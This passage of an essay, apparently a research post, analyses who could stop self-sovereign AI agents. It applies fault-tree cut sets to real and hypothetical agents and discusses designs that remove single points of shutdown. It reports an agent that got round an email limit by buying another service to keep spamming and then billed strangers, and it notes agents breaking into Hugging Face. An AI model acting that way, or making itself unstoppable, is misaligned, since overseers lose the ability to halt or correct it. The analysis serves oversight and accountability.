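The paper's answer is that an agent could specialise in work it can do profitably, or make money only in some periods. That's plausible, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index since April makes it more so. But an agent with intermittent income needs savings to cover the gaps, or somebody to restart it. The paper makes a good case for preparing for such agents, but gives much less reason to believe that an agent running today could replace whatever it lost.

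### When suppliers refuse together

Sellers can refuse an agent that has the money to pay. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later, partly because Muse didn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. JPMorgan has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that the identity company Proof has designed a possible solution, a protocol called x401. It lets a website demand an agent's identity, verified against a person's government ID and biometric signature.

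Such a system could help Muse, because identifiable people use it, but an agent without an owner has nobody whose ID it can show. If shops and hosts adopt identity checks to let ordinary agents in, they will also find it easier to keep ownerless agents out.

The money itself passes through companies that can check identities. Marino and Juels point to exchanges, wallet services that keep their customers' keys, and issuers of dollar-pegged tokens. They also warn that not every company or country enforces these controls well. An agent that suppliers refuse in one place may therefore find others elsewhere.

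An agent with money can replace a lost supplier more easily if suppliers decide independently whether to serve it. Suppose an agent can choose among ten hosts and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing it. If the decisions are unrelated, all ten refuse about once in a thousand times. If all ten rely on the same blocklist, they all refuse half the time. Shared reasons for refusing are fairly common. For example, Infura and Alchemy both blocked requests to Tornado Cash after the US sanctioned it.

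A mild version of this happened in Bottleneck Labs' test. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached the sending limit of its email service and, as the objection predicts, decided on its own to buy a subscription to another with its own money. But it was still spamming people, which gave the new supplier reason to block it, and the supplier did so temporarily after 113 more messages. The agent then billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, and the experimenters halted it and cancelled the invoices.

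Suppliers can stop an agent even if only some of them refuse to serve it. An agent that has 10,000 dollars and earns and spends 40 dollars a day can go on indefinitely. If its cheaper suppliers refuse it and the remaining ones charge twice as much, it loses 40 dollars a day and runs out of money in 250 days. It then stops without anyone switching it off, unless it has found a cheaper supplier or started earning more.

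Qu and colleagues' phrase "prevalence, not existence" is a fair reply to someone who hopes that refusals will prevent every self-sovereign agent. They compare these agents with botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which did lasting damage despite seeming marginal at first. The phrase is much less useful to people who have given money to one particular agent. If suppliers shut down 99 of every 100 self-sovereign agents, such agents still exist, but the donors' agent is almost certainly gone.

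## Working out who can stop a given agent

Donors to an agent need to know which companies and people could stop it, and which of them would have to act together to do so. Fault-tree analysis, which engineers use to answer similar questions about rockets and reactors, works quite well for agents.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains fault tree analysis. The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, such as an engine that doesn't start, and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The main result is a list of minimal cut sets. Each is a group of parts whose joint loss causes the outcome, though losing only some of them wouldn't. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with one member a single point of failure.

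For an agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. Decide what counts as stopping. A month without a grant is one outcome, and a month of grants that a different model chose is another. Each needs its own analysis.
2. List what one decision needs, working back from the payment in small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, Stamatelatos and colleagues write, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst gets to the water company later.
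3. Mark which parts are alternatives. A spare counts only if the agent could still switch to it after losing the original.
4. Write down who controls each part, and whom that party depends on in turn.
5. Find the smallest groups of names that can stop the agent.

Mistakes are easiest to make in the fourth step. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if one part appears in the analysis under two names, a single failure looks like a double one. For example, the machine that runs Sovra, Eigen Labs' cartoonist, is at Google, and so is the key service that can approve a new machine. The analysis should therefore list Google only once, even though the key service makes Sovra seem to have a spare.

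The procedure can test a sales claim in a few minutes. HackQuest's *Promus* describes a hackathon agent program that ties the agent's identity, memory and wallet to a token on a blockchain. The claim is that whoever holds the token holds the agent, and "nobody else has a switch". But the agent reasons by calling Claude through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic can halt it on its own. The token's holder can too, because restoring the agent on a new machine requires the holder's signature. The chain stores only fingerprints of the memory files, so the memory can't be recovered unless someone has kept the files. The claim is more accurate for the identity and wallet, which should survive the loss of a laptop.

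### A worked example

Suppose an agent needs its treasury contract, one host, one signer, and an answer from a model that it can reach through provider A or provider B. Leave the contract aside, since nobody can alter it. The agent halts under this condition, where losing a party includes its refusal:

```
lose host  OR  lose signer  OR  (lose A AND lose B)
```

The minimal cut sets are {host}, {signer} and {A, B}. Losing the host and provider A together would also halt the agent, but that set isn't minimal because losing the host alone is enough.

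The builder now adds a second host, with its own copy of the memory, and splits the key among five signers so that any three can sign. Halting the agent then takes both hosts, both providers, or any three signers. Three signers can be chosen from five in ten ways, so there are 12 minimal cut sets. The smallest have two members, so no single party can halt the agent.

But if A and B both resell the same company's model, that company can halt the agent by withdrawing the model, and the smallest cut set is back to one. The agent still has 40 working combinations of one host, one provider and three signers, but all of them need that model.

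The answer also depends on which outcome the analyst picked. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare two fault trees for the same pipe with two valves in a row. Either valve can keep fuel from arriving, but both have to let it through for fuel to arrive when it shouldn't. The agent's two providers have the opposite arrangement. Both must stop answering to silence the agent, but a bad answer can come from whichever one it asks. Adding provider B therefore makes the agent harder to halt and gives one more company a chance to change the agent's decisions. The builder could require A and B to agree, but then either could halt the agent by not answering.

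### Accidents and refusals

A builder might prefer to express the agent's reliability as a percentage. If each host and signer works 99.9 percent of the time, each provider works 99.5 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the original agent would be down for almost 18 hours a year. With the second host and the split key, it would be down for about 14 minutes.

The estimate of 14 minutes of downtime a year covers only accidents. Multiplying uptimes assumes that one party's failure makes another's no more likely, which is roughly true of server crashes in different places but not of refusals, which often share a reason. One court order can name both hosts, and the same sanctions can bind both providers. Someone who wants to stop the agent will also look for the easiest cut set, whereas accidents aren't targeted. In June, customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. If the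 one model behind A and B became unavailable for that long, the agent would be down for longer than the total expected from accidents over 1,800 years.

Engineers call a milder version of this problem common-cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three spare parts that each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a billion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, they fail together one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

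The analyst can account for a shared cause by adding to the list of parties any court or government that can give orders to each company. If A and B are both American companies, the US government can stop the agent alone, which makes it a cut set with one member, however good the companies' servers are. Moving one of the two services to a foreign provider might change that, unless that provider also relies on an American supplier.

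It would be very hard to say how likely such an order is. Analysts generally leave people's wrong actions out of fault trees, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, because nobody can list them all or estimate their probabilities. Deliberate refusals are at least as hard to predict. But analysts can find a cut set without a probability. The cut set shows who could stop the agent, and the donors can then judge how much they trust those parties.

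### Five agents compared

The table applies the procedure to four real agents, as their public documents describe them, and to a hypothetical one. The unwanted outcome is that the agent stops doing its main work.

The hypothetical agent gives out the weekly grants on the main Ethereum chain. It uses an open-weight model that anyone may run on any of many hosts. Its contract pays when it receives a cryptographic proof that the model made the decision, and nobody can edit any list that the contract relies on. Anyone may post an application to the chain, so no single party can withhold the model's input.

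| Agent | Smallest known cut sets | Effect of losing one | What public documents leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | {Conway} | Halt, unless somebody has rewritten the code to use other suppliers | Whether Conway's service still runs, and whether any automaton has a fallback |
| TEE_HEE, in its first week | {operator of its one machine}, {OpenRouter}, {X} | Halt; OpenRouter could instead have changed the decider | Whether the wallet's key had a backup, and who got the account afterwards |
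| Sovra | {Eigen Labs}, {Google}, {Anthropic}, {X} | Halt, which Eigen Labs can make permanent | Whether several operators now share the key service |
| Costanza | {Google}, {Intel}, {Coinbase} | Halt if Google or Intel withdraws; delay or halt if Coinbase leaves out its transactions | Who can edit the list of approved machines, and how many people bid |
| Hypothetical agent | No single company; {everyone willing to run the model} | Delay while some are still willing, then halt | Whether it would work, since nobody has built it |

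All four real agents have cut sets with one member. Bankless describes Automaton's design goal as survival rather than finishing tasks, but an automaton that manages its money carefully can still stop the day Conway stops operating.

These are only the known cut sets, because Stamatelatos and colleagues' method covers only the failures that an analyst thinks of and considers realistic. A part with missing information should stay in the analysis, marked as undeveloped, the usual term for a cause that nobody has followed further. Costanza's list of approved machines is one such part. If Costanza's builder, Andrew Russell, can remove the only approved machine, {Russell} belongs in the table too. Nvidia might belong there too, because each run uses one of its protected chips, as AInauten's *Show HN* notes. It's unclear whether the contract also needs a current signature from Nvidia.

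### Where the dependence goes

Hu and colleagues point out that technology meant to remove the need for trust often "merely relocates trust" to code, hardware or governance. The compared agents show trust being both removed and relocated.

Open weights remove an agent's dependence on the model's publisher. A contract that checks results removes the dependence on the key holder, and a cryptographic proof removes the dependence on the chip maker as well. Letting anyone run the model removes the need for one particular host, provided that other people do run it.

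Other designs put a new party in the old one's place:

- **A chip maker.** Costanza doesn't have to trust whoever wins the auction to run the right model, but it does have to trust Intel.
- **A committee.** If Eigen Labs splits its key service among nine operators, any four of them can block a restart.
- **A token vote.** An agent on the Internet Computer has no single host, but the holders of the chain's governance token can change the software it runs on.
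- **A market.** Costanza has no permanent operator and instead needs somebody to bid and somebody to donate.

Automaton replaced several model companies with a single reseller, which made things worse.

Moving a dependence from one company to another can still be worth the trouble. A hosting company can easily close one customer's account, and it loses only that customer. Intel can't easily single out Costanza, because it would have to stop vouching for a whole generation of chips, which would cut off many other customers. Costanza is therefore fairly safe from anyone at Intel who dislikes it, but Intel could still end it by accident when it retires old chips.

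A court can give orders to a committee's members, and a thief can bribe them. A token vote has no fixed membership, but if a few people hold most of the tokens, those people can stop the agent. A market is harder to give orders to than either, but if everyone in it loses interest, the agent can stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

### What the hypothetical agent gives up

The hypothetical agent comes closest to being unstoppable, but it would be fairly limited. Its model would be months behind the best hosted models at launch and would later fall years behind, because nobody could replace it. The model would also have to run in the integer version that proofs require and be small enough for its computation to be proved.

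An agent that any stranger could run also couldn't keep secrets, because any stranger would have to be able to read its instructions and memory. It couldn't keep the password to an X account or the API key of a paid service private, so it couldn't do TEE_HEE's job or Sovra's.

Public instructions are fine for grants but bad for trading. Algorithms that invest a group's money face a dilemma called the CoinAlg Bind. If the strategy is public, outsiders can copy it or place their own trades just ahead of the algorithm's and take some of its profit. If the strategy is private, insiders such as its creator can do the same to the other investors. Allen and colleagues, who named the dilemma, proved that it exists in two mathematical models and confirmed it in simulations on real blockchain data. One partial remedy is to randomise the trades inside an enclave to make them harder for insiders to predict,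 but the hypothetical agent has no enclave, so it would have to trade in public and accept the losses.

The cost depends on how quickly the agent has to act. An agent that makes weekly grants only needs somebody willing to start a machine for an hour and make a proof for well under a dollar. An agent that has to react within seconds needs hosts that are always on, and five servers at 10 dollars a day each cost 18,250 dollars a year. Independent hosts might be cheaper. Allen and colleagues cite a claim by the hosting market Akash that it is 70 to 85 percent cheaper than Amazon on average. At 80 percent, the five servers would cost 3,650 dollars a year. Allen and colleagues think small jobs such as inference are probably cheaper on these markets, but they say nobody has systematic benchmarks, so it's hard to predict when a given job will cost less.

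The worst loss is the ability to repair the code. If somebody found a mistake in the code that checks the proofs, they could forge an answer every week and nobody could stop them, although the contract's cap would limit them to 26,000 dollars a year, paid to maintainers on the list. Another change in gas prices could also make the check fail every time. The cut set for that failure is one line of code and includes no company. No grant would ever go out again, even if the model, the hosts and the money were all fine.

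The builder could prevent both disasters by letting a committee replace the check. But the committee could then also stop the agent, just as whoever maintains a firmware list can. If any four of seven members can approve a change, any four of them form a cut set. A waiting period would help, but people who can fix the contract would still be able to break it.

### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong have a term for what the hypothetical agent has a lot of. They call it infrastructural hardness, the degree to which the technical systems under an agent resist "unilateral intervention, termination, or collapse". Six properties contribute to it:

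- how many computers run the agent, and how widely they are spread
- whether the agent alone controls its keys and accounts
- whether changing the rules takes broad agreement
- whether it has enough resources to outlast any one provider
- whether anyone can change its code after deployment
- how far past choices limit later changes

Hu and Rong's idea is useful, partly because it places agents on a scale and partly because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. The same agent can be much harder to stop on some machines than on others. But Hu and Rong don't explain how to combine the six properties, and one company could still halt an agent that does well on nearly all of them. For example, Costanza has no key to steal and no permanent host, but its contract accepts only Google's machines.

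Hu and Rong's example of high hardness is a well-funded agent on a major blockchain with its keys in an enclave. The example doesn't specify who owns the computer containing the enclave. The test is also limited to "unilateral" action, so an agent that two companies could halt with one phone call between them would still pass.

An agent can be hard to overrule but easy to influence. Freysa, another of their examples, was an AI that guarded a prize pool while people tried to talk it into releasing the money. Hu and Rong count it as sovereign within that narrow job because people could change its decision only by persuading it. But one persuasive stranger would be enough to get it to give the money away.

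### Whom to hold responsible

Hu and Rong also argue that hardness makes responsibility disappear. A company that owns undersea cables doesn't answer for what passes through them, any more than a highway authority answers for where drivers go. Validators process transactions without judging their purpose. Neither the owner of a machine nor the maker of its chip can see what runs in the enclave. The agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or jail it. Each party can reasonably point to another, and accountability "systematically evaporates" on the way up. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where many people contribute to a result and none of them did enough to deserve the blame.

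Hu and Rong's argument is fairly convincing about blame but much less so about whether anyone can stop the agent. They write that the parties a regulator might approach can't obey orders that depend on content, such as an order to block a certain kind of decision. However, a host can obey an order to switch off a particular computer without knowing what is in the enclave.

They also write that a validator who refused certain transactions would break the protocol's rules and pay a penalty. That isn't true of Ethereum at present, where whoever assembles a block can leave transactions out. The proposed FOCIL upgrade would partly change this if developers adopt it.

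To stop an agent, a government needs to reach every member of just one cut set. It can do this even though an agent on a global network has no home country and no country's law fully covers it. Google, Intel and Coinbase are all American companies, and any of them could halt or at least delay Costanza, so American law can reach it easily even if half of its bidders live elsewhere.

Hu and Rong partly accept this. Later in the same paper, they say people still have some influence over these agents through the token markets that fund them, the providers that sell them computing, and coordinated action by parties who can't do much alone.

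### Able to stop it, but not willing

Someone who can stop an agent must also know which agent is causing the trouble, be allowed to act, and want to. The ability, knowledge, permission, and motive can easily belong to different people. In July, Hugging Face had good reason to stop the agents that had broken into its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them, and for days it didn't know the agents were its own.

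Suppose that a cleverly written message persuades Costanza to give all its donations to a badly run charity. The donors can't switch anything off. Google can, which makes {Google} a cut set, but it would have to withdraw a type of machine that many other customers use, and it almost certainly wouldn't do that over a few dollars a day. Russell may feel responsible, but if he told the truth about having no control, he can't stop it either.

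Someone would be more likely to stop the agent if the harm were much greater. If an agent like Costanza started paying people to commit crimes, a government could order Google to act, and Google would have both the authority and a strong motive to do so. So a part that somebody can stop provides some protection, mainly against harms serious enough to get the attention of a large company or a government, though small harms may go on for years.

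The donors to the grant agent have the opposite worry, since they want it to keep running. Nobody has a motive to stop it today, but that should give them little comfort. Anthropic had no wish to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it, but it was ordered to. It makes sense for donors to list everyone who could stop the agent. People the agent might harm can count only on those who would notice a problem, have the authority to act and be willing to use it, and there may be no such person even for an agent with four single points of failure.

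A builder can address the empty list before launch. Hu and Rong suggest studying which rules developers could build in beforehand, and mention "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for what an agent does later even without day-to-day control. The builder could give a named group the power to pause the agent, publish the conditions under which the group must do so, and provide an address for complaints. This would add a cut set whose members know that stopping the agent is their job, though builders who advertise their agents as unstoppable are unlikely to add one.
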